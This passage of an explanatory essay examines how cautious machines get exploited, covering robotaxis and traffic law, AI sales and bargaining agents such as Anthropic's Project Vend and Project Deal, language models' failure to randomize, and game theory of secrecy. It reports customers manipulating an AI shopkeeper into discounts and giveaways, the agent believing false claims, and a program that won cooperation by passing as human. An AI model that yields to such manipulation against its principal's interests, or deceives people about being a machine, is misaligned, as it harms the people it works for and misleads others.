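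Hand signals bring back the problem of exploitation. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. A car that obeyed anybody who raised a hand in the road would be very easy to stop, and people in San Francisco already know how to trap a Waymo without wearing a uniform. But if the car required proof of authority, it would ignore a real officer in plain clothes, or a passer-by keeping traffic away from an injured person in the road.

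Signals to stop and signals to drive through a red light carry different risks, so they may call for different defaults. A stranger who wrongly stops the car delays its passengers and may expose them to harassment, but one who wrongly sends it through a red light could get somebody killed. A car could therefore stop for almost anyone but go against a red light only when signaled by someone it can identify as an official. Pranksters could still stop the car, but this rule would limit what else they could make it do.

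### How good a driver the law expects

None of the American actions sets out how well a car must drive overall. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer by requiring the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, since it excludes tired, drunk and impatient drivers. British courts already use nearly the same phrase to judge people, because careless driving means driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver.

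The Act also requires that a self-driving car can travel legally, which it defines as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The risk doesn't have to be zero, so a car that occasionally misreads a sign could still qualify. It is less clear whether a company could deliberately program a small violation and call the risk acceptably low, and that will probably have to be settled in the safety principles. The Act also largely settles who is responsible for the driving. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for how it drives, and the company behind the system answers to the regulator. The government said in 2025 that it intended to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

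UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, is stricter on both points. The system must follow the traffic rules of the country it is driving in and keep a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead, which is 1.5 seconds at 50 kilometers an hour. The aggressive driver in the model by Kesting and colleagues keeps a gap of 1.0 second. Under the UN rule, a maker could still offer passengers a choice of driving styles, but none could follow that closely.

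Germany has gone furthest toward strict legality. Under its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, a driverless car that could continue only by breaking traffic law must enter a state of minimal risk, which usually means stopping somewhere safe. It then proposes a maneuver to a human supervisor, who can approve it remotely. A German robotaxi stuck behind a delivery van beside a solid line would therefore have to stop and wait for approval, whereas Waymo's cars in San Francisco now go around. The German rule keeps a person accountable for each exception, but it also delays everyone behind the car. If ten cars are queuing and approval takes 30 seconds, their combined delay is five minutes.

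### Keeping to the law or to the flow of traffic

The strongest argument against always obeying traffic law concerns speed. If freeway traffic is moving at 75 miles an hour where the limit is 65, a car that keeps to 65 forces everyone behind it to brake or change lanes. In 1964 the American researcher David Solomon published a study of rural highways in which drivers much slower or much faster than average had more crashes, and people have cited it ever since as evidence that drivers should keep up with traffic.

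Later work supports Solomon's finding that fast driving is riskier, but not his finding that slow driving is. Some of his slow cars were probably turning or stopping when they crashed, which would make slow driving look more dangerous than it is. In 1997, Kloeden and colleagues studied crashes in Adelaide in zones with a limit of 60 kilometers an hour. The risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with each 5 kilometers an hour above the limit, and they found no added risk for drivers below it. The study doesn't settle the matter for freeways, but most robotaxi trips are on city streets like the ones it covered.

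Waymo's record also counts against the idea that a law-abiding car is a hazard to those behind it. Teoh and colleagues found no sign that other drivers ran into the back of Waymos more often than into human-driven cars through 2024, before residents noticed the firmer driving. A driver 60 meters behind a car going 10 miles an hour slower has about 13 seconds to react, compared with less than two if the car ahead is stopped in the lane.

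A milder proposal is to let automated vehicles exceed the speed limit within the margin that police already tolerate. The British law commissions asked about this in the same consultation that covered edging through pedestrians. Police guidance there suggests a margin of 10 percent plus 2 miles an hour, or 35 in a 30 zone. The extra speed matters for a pedestrian. With a half-second reaction and hard braking, a car doing 30 stops in just under 20 meters, while a car doing 35 is still going about 20 miles an hour at that point. The margin exists partly because speedometers and human attention are imperfect, and a computer that can hold 30 exactly has less need of it. If a whole fleet used it all the time, 35 would become the real limit.

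The case for breaking a rule is stronger when obeying it achieves nothing, as with the delivery van, or when two rules conflict. Matching human drivers makes sense there because other people already expect it. But a regulator can write an exception into the law for those cases, so that everyone else on the road also knows what to expect. Idaho has let cyclists treat a stop sign as a yield sign since 1982, so a driver there can know from the rulebook that a bicycle might not stop. If a slow roll through an empty intersection is safe for a car with cameras on every side, Tesla could have asked for the same kind of change.

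Most firm driving is legal, and none of these recalls or restrictions applied to it. An operator can do a lot to discourage people from taking advantage of its cars without having them speed or roll through stop signs.

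## Software agents that bargain and sell

The trade-off also arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots, which now act as agents that buy, sell and haggle on people's behalf. A seller's agent that readily lowers its price is easy to deal with, but customers who know this have no reason to pay the full price.

### A shop that gave discounts to people who asked

In *Project Vend*, a language model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, set up a refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers over the office chat system. Its instructions were to make a profit.

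Employees talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and many other people then used the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25 percent employee discount if 99 percent of its customers were employees, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days. Because nearly every customer qualified, the discount was in effect a general price cut. If an item costs the shop $8 and sells for $10, a 25 percent discount turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss.

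The shop lost money partly because people took advantage of Claudius and partly because of its own mistakes. The steepest loss came when Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without checking its costs. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soda that cost $15 online. The total loss therefore doesn't show how much was due to exploitation, just as a robotaxi's slowness in a crowd doesn't show how much people are exploiting it.

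Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it gave in when only the shop's profit was at stake. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests.

### Stricter procedures and a second agent

In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and opened shops in New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Its new instructions also required it to research the price and delivery time before replying to a request for a new product. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic counts the required procedures among the changes that helped most.

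The company also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which had to approve all financial decisions and told Claudius not to price anything below a 50 percent margin. The effect depended on the kind of concession:

| Concession to customers | After the manager arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Fell by about 80 percent |
| Items given away | Halved |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

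A refund on a $10 item costs the shop $10, as much as four 25 percent discounts, so the manager may have saved little or nothing. The manager turned down more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots. The company suspects the shop began making money despite its manager.

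The improvement is hard to credit to any one change, because Anthropic made several around the same time and its employees were also getting tired of pressing for deals. Some had moved on to other tricks. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a certain name for the manager, and Claudius believed it. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* also found ways to get things for free when Anthropic gave them the system. A rule that limits discounts does little if the agent believes whatever customers tell it.

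Andon Labs has since gone beyond vending machines and opened a store and a café. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent runs each business, and other agents handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Splitting up the work had helped in Project Vend, where a separate agent took over custom merchandise. Ordinary shoppers may pressure an AI seller less than Anthropic's staff did, since the staff were partly testing it for fun.

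### What an agreeable style costs

Experiments in which agents bargain with each other measure more directly how much an agent loses by being agreeable. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people write instructions for bargaining agents, all running on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and ran about 120,000 negotiations among them. Agents with warmer instructions reached deals more often but got less out of each one, while agents with more dominant instructions got more.

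Warm agents can still earn more on average if they close more deals, because a failed negotiation usually earns nothing. An agent that makes $5 per deal and closes 90 percent of its negotiations averages $4.50 per negotiation, while one that makes $6 per deal but closes 70 percent averages $4.20. In negotiations over several issues at once, where both sides can gain by trading concessions, the warm agents did better overall.

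Closing nearly every deal can also be a sign that an agent gives too much away. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of 13 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest agreement rate at 99.9 percent, but scored 0.522 for how much of the available gain it captured, compared with 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6. In the simulated refund negotiations in *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agents instructed to be highly agreeable had conceded more than 40 percent by the final turns, while disagreeable ones conceded less than 10 percent for most of the conversation.

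A person who knows an agent's habits can choose the best reply to them. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that agents could work out what the other side valued but didn't reliably use this to get a better deal. The final agreement depended heavily on the opening offers, so a customer who knows this has reason to open with an extreme one. *NegotiationArena*, an earlier set of tests, found that bluffing tactics such as pretending to be desperate could improve an agent's payoff by 20 percent.

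Some of an agent's bargaining habits depend on which model it uses. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from three companies. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen. As a seller against other companies' models, the strongest Qwen model got only 27 percent of the gains. A buyer who learns that a supplier uses this model can therefore hold out for a better price.

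Liang and Xu also found that the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for mid-tier models and zero for the strongest. Better models therefore largely avoid this mistake, but they create a new imbalance if only one side has them.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured that imbalance with real belongings. Claude agents bought and sold on behalf of 69 employees, without checking back with them, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the version of the market that counted. In parallel versions, Anthropic randomly assigned people either the large model Opus 4.5 or the small model Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These gaps are large relative to the median price of $12.

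People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4, the midpoint, meant fair, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Someone whose agent bargains badly may never find out, whereas a passenger delayed by a pedestrian who makes a robotaxi stop can see what happened.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect in Project Deal. This may not contradict the result for dominant agents, because an effect that shows up in 120,000 negotiations could easily go undetected in a market of 69 people.

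Buyers' agents have a different weakness. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers and others represented the businesses. Depending on the model and setting, the buyers' agents took the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never took the third. Answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so it could gain more by replying faster than by lowering its price. The test used 2025 models, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

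Fewer experiments test how people bargain against agents. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with older models in a game of trading colored chips. The models proposed more generous trades than people did and accepted most offers. GPT-4o agents still captured 62 percent of the possible gains in the middle version of the game, against 59 percent for people. But people and models played in separate groups, so people had no chance to exploit the models' generosity.

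### Whether language models can randomize

A seller can make itself harder to exploit by being unpredictable. Some shops hold sales at irregular times so that customers can't simply wait for the next one. An agent doing this has to choose the right probabilities and then follow them.

Language models have trouble making random choices with set probabilities. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a probability of 49 percent and "0" otherwise, and the models answered "0" nearly every time. In a game that called for a mixed strategy, the models worked out the right probabilities but didn't follow them. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that neither step-by-step reasoning nor changing the settings that control a model's randomness solved the problem.

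The newer models that Foster tested, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the same trouble, and their preference for the move with the largest prize can be costly. With a base prize of $10, the payoffs in that game are as follows, with the model's first:

| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Model plays Top** | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| **Model plays Bottom** | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

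In equilibrium the model plays Top half the time and the opponent plays Left one time in eight. The model's expected payoff is then $18.75 and the opponent's is $15. An opponent who knows that the model plays Top 95 percent of the time should always play Right, which earns 0.95 × $20 + 0.05 × $10 = $19.50 on average. The model's expected payoff then falls to $10.50, so playing Top too often costs the model $8.25 and earns the opponent an extra $4.50.

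When the prizes gave the models no reason to prefer either option, the three commercial models picked the one listed first in the instructions in at least 348 of 360 answers. Showing a model its past choices didn't make it follow a set probability reliably. Even with a random-number tool, most of the models remained exploitable in the game because they still chose the wrong probabilities. A company could avoid this by having ordinary software choose the probabilities and make the draw, as the airport police do with their patrols.

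### How a market differs from a road

Testing whether a car will yield risks injury, but a customer who is refused a discount loses only a few seconds of typing and can ask again. If a sales agent grants one request in ten at random and treats each request as new, a customer who asks 22 times has about a 90 percent chance of getting the discount. The customer's own agent could send all 22 messages unattended. Random refusal therefore does little to deter repeated requests unless the seller decides once per customer and keeps to that decision.

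Copies of an agent also behave alike. Robotaxis in a fleet share software too, but nobody can rent a private one to practice on. Anyone can pay for access to a popular language model, give it a seller's instructions and rehearse until a tactic works. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, count it as an advantage for research that an agent can start each negotiation with the same personality, even after a hostile one. But an agent that starts fresh each time also doesn't grow wary after turning down ten hagglers, as a shopkeeper would.

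A seller can credibly threaten to let a customer walk away because a refusal injures nobody, whereas a car that wrongly refuses to give way could kill somebody. Suppose again that an item costs the shop $8 and sells for $10, and a customer offers $8.50. Agreeing earns 50 cents. Refusing earns $2 if the customer buys anyway and nothing if they leave, so refusing is better if more than one in four such customers would buy anyway. If the agent refuses and the customer leaves, the shop loses only the 50 cents it would have earned by agreeing.

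Haggling also raises a question of fairness that yielding at random doesn't. If a car decides at random who waits at the curb, everyone has the same odds and the unlucky lose five seconds. An agent that lowers its price under pressure charges polite customers more than pushy ones for the same item, and customers who compare receipts will see the difference. In Project Deal, the price also depended on which model a person happened to get. A price tag avoids most of this because it publicly commits the seller to a fixed price.

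### Which remedies carry over

Fixed limits carry over well to software agents that bargain. A program can check every deal and block any that would lose money, and Liang and Xu consider this check necessary for weaker models. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) goes further by having a fixed program set every price, while the language model only writes the messages. A customer therefore cannot change the price by flattering or misleading the model.

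Limits on a selling agent have to cover everything it can give away. In Project Vend, a rule about profit margins did not stop refunds. A minimum price limits the loss on each sale but does not protect the profit, because an agent that gives in to pressure will eventually sell to everyone at the minimum. Keeping the minimum secret is weak protection if customers can find it by trying repeatedly.

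Sellers can also make an agent firmer by changing how patient it is. In a standard model of bargaining, two sides take turns making offers, and each side keeps only a fraction δ of the value for every round of delay. The side that makes the first offer gets a share of

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

where δ₁ is its own patience and δ₂ is the other side's. If both are 0.9, the first side gets 53 percent. If it raises its own patience to 0.95, it gets 69 percent. Liang and Xu found that the patience they wrote into the instructions explained 90 percent of the variation in who got what that their experiment was designed to produce. An owner who is in a hurry can tell the agent to bargain as if it weren't. This is a form of commitment, but both sides in the experiment knew each other's setting. In a real market anyone can claim to be patient, so the claim is worth less.

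A software agent running a shop can refer decisions to a person more easily than a self-driving car, which rarely has time to wait for an answer. Bansal and colleagues recommend referral particularly for high-stakes purchases. In Project Vend, Claudius and its manager agent were about to agree to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead when an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. But people can't check every decision. The manager agent handled more than 900 requests for leniency, and a person spending two minutes on each would have needed 30 hours, for a business with only a few vending machines. Referral therefore makes sense only for unusual requests or those above a certain value.

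Remembering past conduct also works better in a shop than on the road. A fleet of robotaxis would have to recognize faces to know who had cut in before, but an online seller already has customer accounts, and Claudius had customer records in the second phase. An agent could use such records to notice that a customer has asked for refunds on their last five orders, then respond with something like tit-for-tat. Treating customers differently because of what they did is also easier to defend than rewarding whoever haggles best. But new accounts are usually free, so the seller has to make old ones worth keeping, for example by offering returns only to established customers.

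A market can also change its rules so that agents lose less by being predictable. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, bidders always do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. If one bidder values the item at $10 and the only rival values it at $7, the first wins and pays $7. The rival couldn't have won at a profit even by knowing the $10 in advance. A dishonest seller could still profit from knowing it, by planting a fake bid of $9.90 to raise the price.

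In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran auctions of this kind with two language models, 30 times each. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most. One model bid its true value every time. The other did so only once, though its bids were usually close. Whether an agent bids honestly therefore depends on the model, even when honesty is the best strategy.

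## Whether cautious defaults should be kept secret

A maker whose machine gives way could also try to stop people from finding out. The argument for secrecy has four premises:

1. People exploit caution that they know about.
2. They don't exploit caution that they don't know about.
3. The maker can keep them from knowing.
4. What the maker gains is worth more than what secrecy costs in safety and accountability.

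How well the arguments about secrecy hold depends on what the maker hides. It could hide that the machine is automated at all, as Volvo planned to do with its test cars. It could disclose the automation but hide the rule, for example that the car brakes for anyone who steps into the road. It could publish the rule but hide an exact threshold, such as how near the curb a person has to stand before the car yields. Or it could hide only the outcome of a random draw, such as which airport terminal the police will patrol today.

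### What drivers do when someone tells them the rule

Driving experiments suggest that people take advantage of a car because they know how it will act, not merely because it is automated. *In the driver's mind* (2024) tested whether drivers overtake more boldly when the oncoming car is automated. Participants knew whether the car was automated, but the researchers hadn't told them how automated cars behaved, and they overtook no differently. The paper compares this result with five earlier studies of the gaps drivers accept. In the two studies that described the automated cars' behavior to participants, drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of those cars. The three that gave no description found no significant difference.

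*Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* (Reddy, Raju and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail the two studies that found an effect. In a simulator experiment by Trende and colleagues, automated and ordinary cars drove alike, but participants had heard that the automated ones drove to avoid collisions, and they pulled out in front of those more often. In the Wizard of Oz experiment by Soni and colleagues, the gaps in front of the supposedly automated car shrank further after drivers received positive information about such cars.

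These results support keeping the rule secret from people who have no other way to learn it, but drivers on public roads can find it out without a briefing. The drivers whom Alhuraish and colleagues studied cut in closer in front of Waymos than in front of other cars, even though nobody had briefed them. They had presumably watched the cars, heard about them or guessed.

### Why being known can pay

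The case for secrecy takes for granted that a player loses by being known. In many games the opposite is true. The computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm gave a small example in 2006, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top earns the leader more than Bottom whichever column the follower picks. If both choose at the same time, the follower expects Top and plays Left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to Bottom and the follower knows it, the follower's best reply is Right, and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to a coin toss between the rows, the follower averages 0.5 from either column, and the leader averages 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie by playing Right. A leader who doesn't want to rely on how the follower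 breaks the tie can commit to playing Bottom 51 percent of the time, which makes Right strictly better for the follower and still earns the leader 3.49.

A leader who keeps the strategy secret goes back to earning 2. More generally, if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game without commitment, because it could commit to its strategy from that equilibrium.

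A company whose car always yields can't benefit in this way, because pedestrians who know the strategy respond by stepping out. The company wants them to respond to a strategy the car isn't following. In the table, the equivalent is a leader who announces the coin toss and then secretly plays Top every time. The leader gets 4 as long as the follower keeps playing Right. But the follower gets 0 instead of 0.5 and will switch to Left on noticing the pattern, which leaves the leader with 2.

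Pedestrians could learn quite soon that the cars always stop. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the cars always stop and that they stop nine times in ten. After seeing 22 cars stop and none drive on, this person should be 91 percent sure that they always stop, and after 44 cars, 99 percent sure. They can learn this by watching other people step out. The company could keep pedestrians unsure only by having the cars sometimes drive on, and that random yielding would injure people.

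### What the police gain by hiding a patrol

Research on security has found cases in which secrecy beats commitment. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues (2017) describe a police station that protects three districts, A, B and C, and is equally likely to have one or two patrols on any given day. If an unguarded district is attacked, the police lose 12 in A or B and 2 in C, and the attacker gains the same amount. Neither side gains or loses anything from an attack on a guarded district.

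If the police show how many patrols they have, their best strategy with one patrol is to split its time between A and B, and they lose 6 on average. With two patrols, they guard A and B seven eighths of the time each and C a quarter of the time, and lose 1.5. Suppose instead that they always hide the second patrol, so the attacker sees one patrol every day. On days with two, the patrols guard A and B all the time. The attacker expects to gain 3 from A or B, more than C offers, so it attacks one of them. The police then lose nothing on days with two patrols and 6 on days with one.

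The attacker in this example knows that the police hide the second patrol and how often there is one, but can't tell whether there is one on a given day. In the model, the police can show fewer patrols than they have but never more, so they can hide strength but not weakness. A company that hides an always-yield rule is trying to hide weakness, which the model rules out.

Guo and colleagues conclude that secrecy is better mainly when one side's loss is nearly the other's gain. They change one number in their example so that the police gain 8 if they catch an attack on C. If both patrols are visible, all three districts are equally attractive to the attacker, and the model assumes that the attacker then chooses the one best for the police, which is C. The police average ¼ × 8 − ¾ × 2 = 0.5, compared with 0 if they hide a patrol. At a street crossing, the two sides' interests are much less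 opposed, because a crash is the worst outcome for both the car and the pedestrian.

The police may also not know whether an attacker has been watching them. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, showed that this often doesn't matter, because in a broad class of security games the best strategy to commit to in public is also an equilibrium strategy against an attacker who hasn't watched. Programs used at Los Angeles airport and by the US Federal Air Marshals are based on a model in which the attacker knows the defender's strategy, and only the schedule drawn at random for each day needs to stay secret.

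### Unmarked cars

Hiding which cars are automated works more like hiding a patrol, because people can know that some cars drive themselves without knowing which. In 2016 Volvo planned to put 100 self-driving cars on London's main roads in 2018, and Discover's *Volvo Fears Human Drivers Will Bully Driverless Cars* reported that they would look like any other Volvo. Erik Coelingh, a senior technical leader at Volvo, expected people to brake harshly in front of marked cars or get in their way. According to IBTimes UK's *Autonomous Volvos will look like normal cars to prevent bullying*, he admitted he wasn't sure, and said comparing marked and unmarked cars would be scientifically interesting. Volvo left them all unmarked "to be on the safe side".

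Yvkoff (2016), in *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, connected the plan to Millard-Ball's premise that people can tell which cars drive themselves, and pointed out that the protection would disappear if all cars became automated. The protection could last a long time against pedestrians. Suppose that one human driver in 1,000 would fail to stop for someone who stepped out, and that automated cars always stop. As with random yielding, a pedestrian with five seconds to gain should wait if the chance of a crash is above 1 in 200,000, which it is as long as human drivers make up more than 1 in 200 of the cars. Drivers who cut in have less to fear. If they count a dented door as a loss of 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours), the protection ends once half of the cars are automated.

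This disguise works only for cars with a person at the wheel, like Volvo's planned test cars or a Tesla with its driver-assistance system switched on. It fails for a robotaxi because anyone can see that nobody is in the driver's seat.

Hiding the automation can also backfire if the car drives firmly. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022) had 95 people pull out of side roads in a driving simulator. When drivers could recognize the automated cars, they left larger gaps in front of firm ones than in front of defensive ones. When they couldn't, they accepted smaller gaps in traffic with firm cars than with defensive ones. The firm cars weren't very aggressive. According to the 2025 paper, which uses the same simulator experiment, both kinds kept to the speed limit, and the firm ones followed 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead instead of 3.5. A maker whose cars drive like this would therefore do better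 to mark them.

That advantage delays other drivers, however. When Reddy and colleagues put the drivers' choices into a traffic simulation, recognizable firm cars were among those that caused the longest delays for people waiting on the side road. A simulation that left out how drivers adapt to automated cars underestimated such delays by up to 75 percent.

In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), most of the 37 participants wanted to be able to tell automated vehicles from ordinary ones. They wanted this for safety, to predict what the vehicle would do, and so that someone could be held accountable after an accident. The paper prints a ChatGPT summary of the interviews and gives no exact count. A cyclist who expects a glance from the driver at a junction needs to know that the person behind the wheel may not be driving. Mercedes-Benz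 has taken the opposite approach from Volvo, with turquoise lights that show when its automated driving system is on. California and Nevada approved the lights in December 2023.

Software agents can pass as human more easily than cars can, and there is better evidence that they benefit from it. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Some played against a person and others against a program, and the researchers truthfully told about half of them which one they were playing. The program got more cooperation than human players did, but only from people who thought it was human. When people knew it was a program, cooperation fell by about 10 percentage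 points and did not recover, even though the program kept cooperating. Telling a further 190 participants that people do better if they treat the program like a human made no difference.

People were less willing to cooperate with a machine. They weren't exploiting known caution, because the program punished players who kept cheating. Players who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so the deception may have helped some of the people it fooled. But Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a machine can't ask for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine. People could only agree to it in advance, as a general policy. California has decided against such a policy for some uses. Since July 2019, it has banned using a bot online to mislead people about its being a bot in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

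### How a threshold leaks

A maker that discloses its rule could still hide the exact numbers in it, but anyone who can test the machine repeatedly can find them. Suppose a sales agent accepts any price above a secret minimum between $0 and $100. A customer asks whether it would take $50. If it refuses, the minimum is at least $50, and the customer asks about $75. Each answer halves the range, so seven answers narrow it to 100/2⁷ dollars, or about 78 cents.

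The seller can add noise by having the agent give the wrong answer at random one time in ten. The customer can then ask each question five times and go with the majority, which takes 35 questions instead of 7 and finds the right range about 94 percent of the time. Another software agent could ask the extra questions within minutes, while the seller would lose one good offer in ten from customers who weren't testing anything.

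Testing a car is slower, because each try is a real encounter in traffic and nobody can set the distance precisely. But thousands of people can pool their observations of the same fleet. The maker could change the threshold with every software update, which would make the old observations useless, including to people who had relied on them to stay out of the way.

People have organized to uncover rules that affect them more than a robotaxi's rules do. When the German credit agency SCHUFA kept its scoring formula secret, a campaign called OpenSCHUFA collected credit records from volunteers to work it out. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) cites this campaign and an earlier paper in which Hardt and colleagues warned that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its results.

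### The case for opaque incentives

Economists have made a better case for a kind of secrecy in which the rule is public and only a random draw is hidden. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they didn't know what the test would cover. Publishing the criteria gives people a reason to work only toward them. American law schools, for example, have cut full-time enrollment to raise the median test scores that a well-known ranking counted.

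In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which one is easier, but the employer doesn't. The employer wants both done. Suppose the worker has ten hours, and one task pays $20 an hour and the other $10. A worker who knows which task pays more will spend all ten hours on it. Now suppose a coin toss after the work is done decides which task pays $20. An even split earns $150 for certain, while ten hours on one task earns either $200 or $100. If working on the easier task is worth an extra dollar an hour to the worker, spending all ten hours on it is worth only $5 more on average than an even split and could pay $50 less, so a cautious worker will do both tasks.

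Opaque pay schemes expose workers to more risk, so the employer has to pay them higher wages. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract is better than an opaque one if the worker doesn't privately know which task is easier, if the worker isn't averse enough to risk, or if the employer doesn't much need both tasks done. Opaque schemes can be better when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure results accurately.

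These conditions make the scheme a poor fit for road traffic. It works by making people who dislike risk more careful, and those who step out in front of cars probably dislike risk less than most. It also assumes that the worst outcome of the draw is a smaller paycheck, not an injury.

### Who loses when the rule is hidden

The gain from secrecy is small for any one car. If 20 people a day push in front of a robotaxi and each delays it by five seconds, perfect secrecy would save it less than two minutes a day. Some of the harm from secrecy falls on people who aren't trying to exploit anything.

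Ghalme and colleagues study this cost in lending. A bank that expects applicants to improve their records to impress it, for example by opening extra credit cards, can compensate by raising its cutoff. Suppose people with a score of 600 or more are good risks, and anyone can raise their score by up to 50 points if a loan depends on it. The bank sets the cutoff at 650. If everybody knows the cutoff, good risks raise their scores to 650 and get their loans, while everyone who starts below 600 falls short.

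Now suppose the bank hides the bar and applicants guess it is 640. Someone with a score of 610 raises it to 640 and is refused. Someone at 645 sees no need to do anything and is refused too. The guess was off by only 10 points, but all the good applicants between 600 and 650 lose their loans. Guessing too high does less damage. If applicants guess 660, only those between 600 and 610 give up, because they believe they can't reach it.

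Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the bank's error rate when it hides its rule minus its error rate when it publishes the rule. They measured it on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American lending website. When applicants had to infer the rule from a few other people's results, hiding it raised the bank's error rate by about 9 percentage points. Even with 4,096 examples each, the difference was about 4 points. With few examples, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants failed to get a loan they would have got under a published rule. Applicants with few connections on the site did worst, since they had fewer results to learn from. One would have got the loan without changing anything, but most of the people she knew had been refused, so she altered her record and was refused too.

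The result applies to a bank that hides a rule it designed for applicants who know it, so it doesn't show that secrecy is always worse for the bank than openness. If the bank could predict exactly what applicants would guess, it could adjust the rule to account for their guesses, and in some cases hiding the rule even lowers the error rate. But a bank that keeps its rule secret usually doesn't know what applicants believe about it.

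Secrecy can hurt pedestrians in the same way. Like the creditworthy applicant, someone with the right of way at a marked crosswalk has to guess what will make the car stop, as Geoffrey Fowler did when Waymos kept failing to stop for him in San Francisco. If Waymo published how close to the curb a person should stand, people with a right to cross would gain the most.

### What lawyers make of the gaming argument

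Legal scholars disagree about how seriously to take the risk of gaming. In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky describe how people change their behavior to get better results from an algorithm, and how its owner changes the algorithm in response. They argue that the law can encourage or discourage either side, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness and efficiency. On this account, a published rule that works well at first may not work for long.

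Cofone and Strandburg (2019) think that owners exaggerate the danger of gaming. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, they argue that people can game an algorithm in only a narrow range of situations, even if its owner discloses a lot. They propose looking at how closely the algorithm's evidence is tied to what ought to decide the matter, how easily people can change that evidence, and whether changing it leads to a wrong decision.

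By this analysis, braking for people in the road is a good policy for a robotaxi. Anyone can make the car stop by stepping off the curb, but they really are in danger once they do, so braking is right whatever their motive. Giving a discount to anyone who claims to be an employee is a bad policy for a sales agent, because anyone can make that claim and a false one leads to a wrong price. However, the analysis leaves out the effect on the robotaxi's passenger, who loses five seconds when a pedestrian steps out to make the car stop, even though braking is the right decision.

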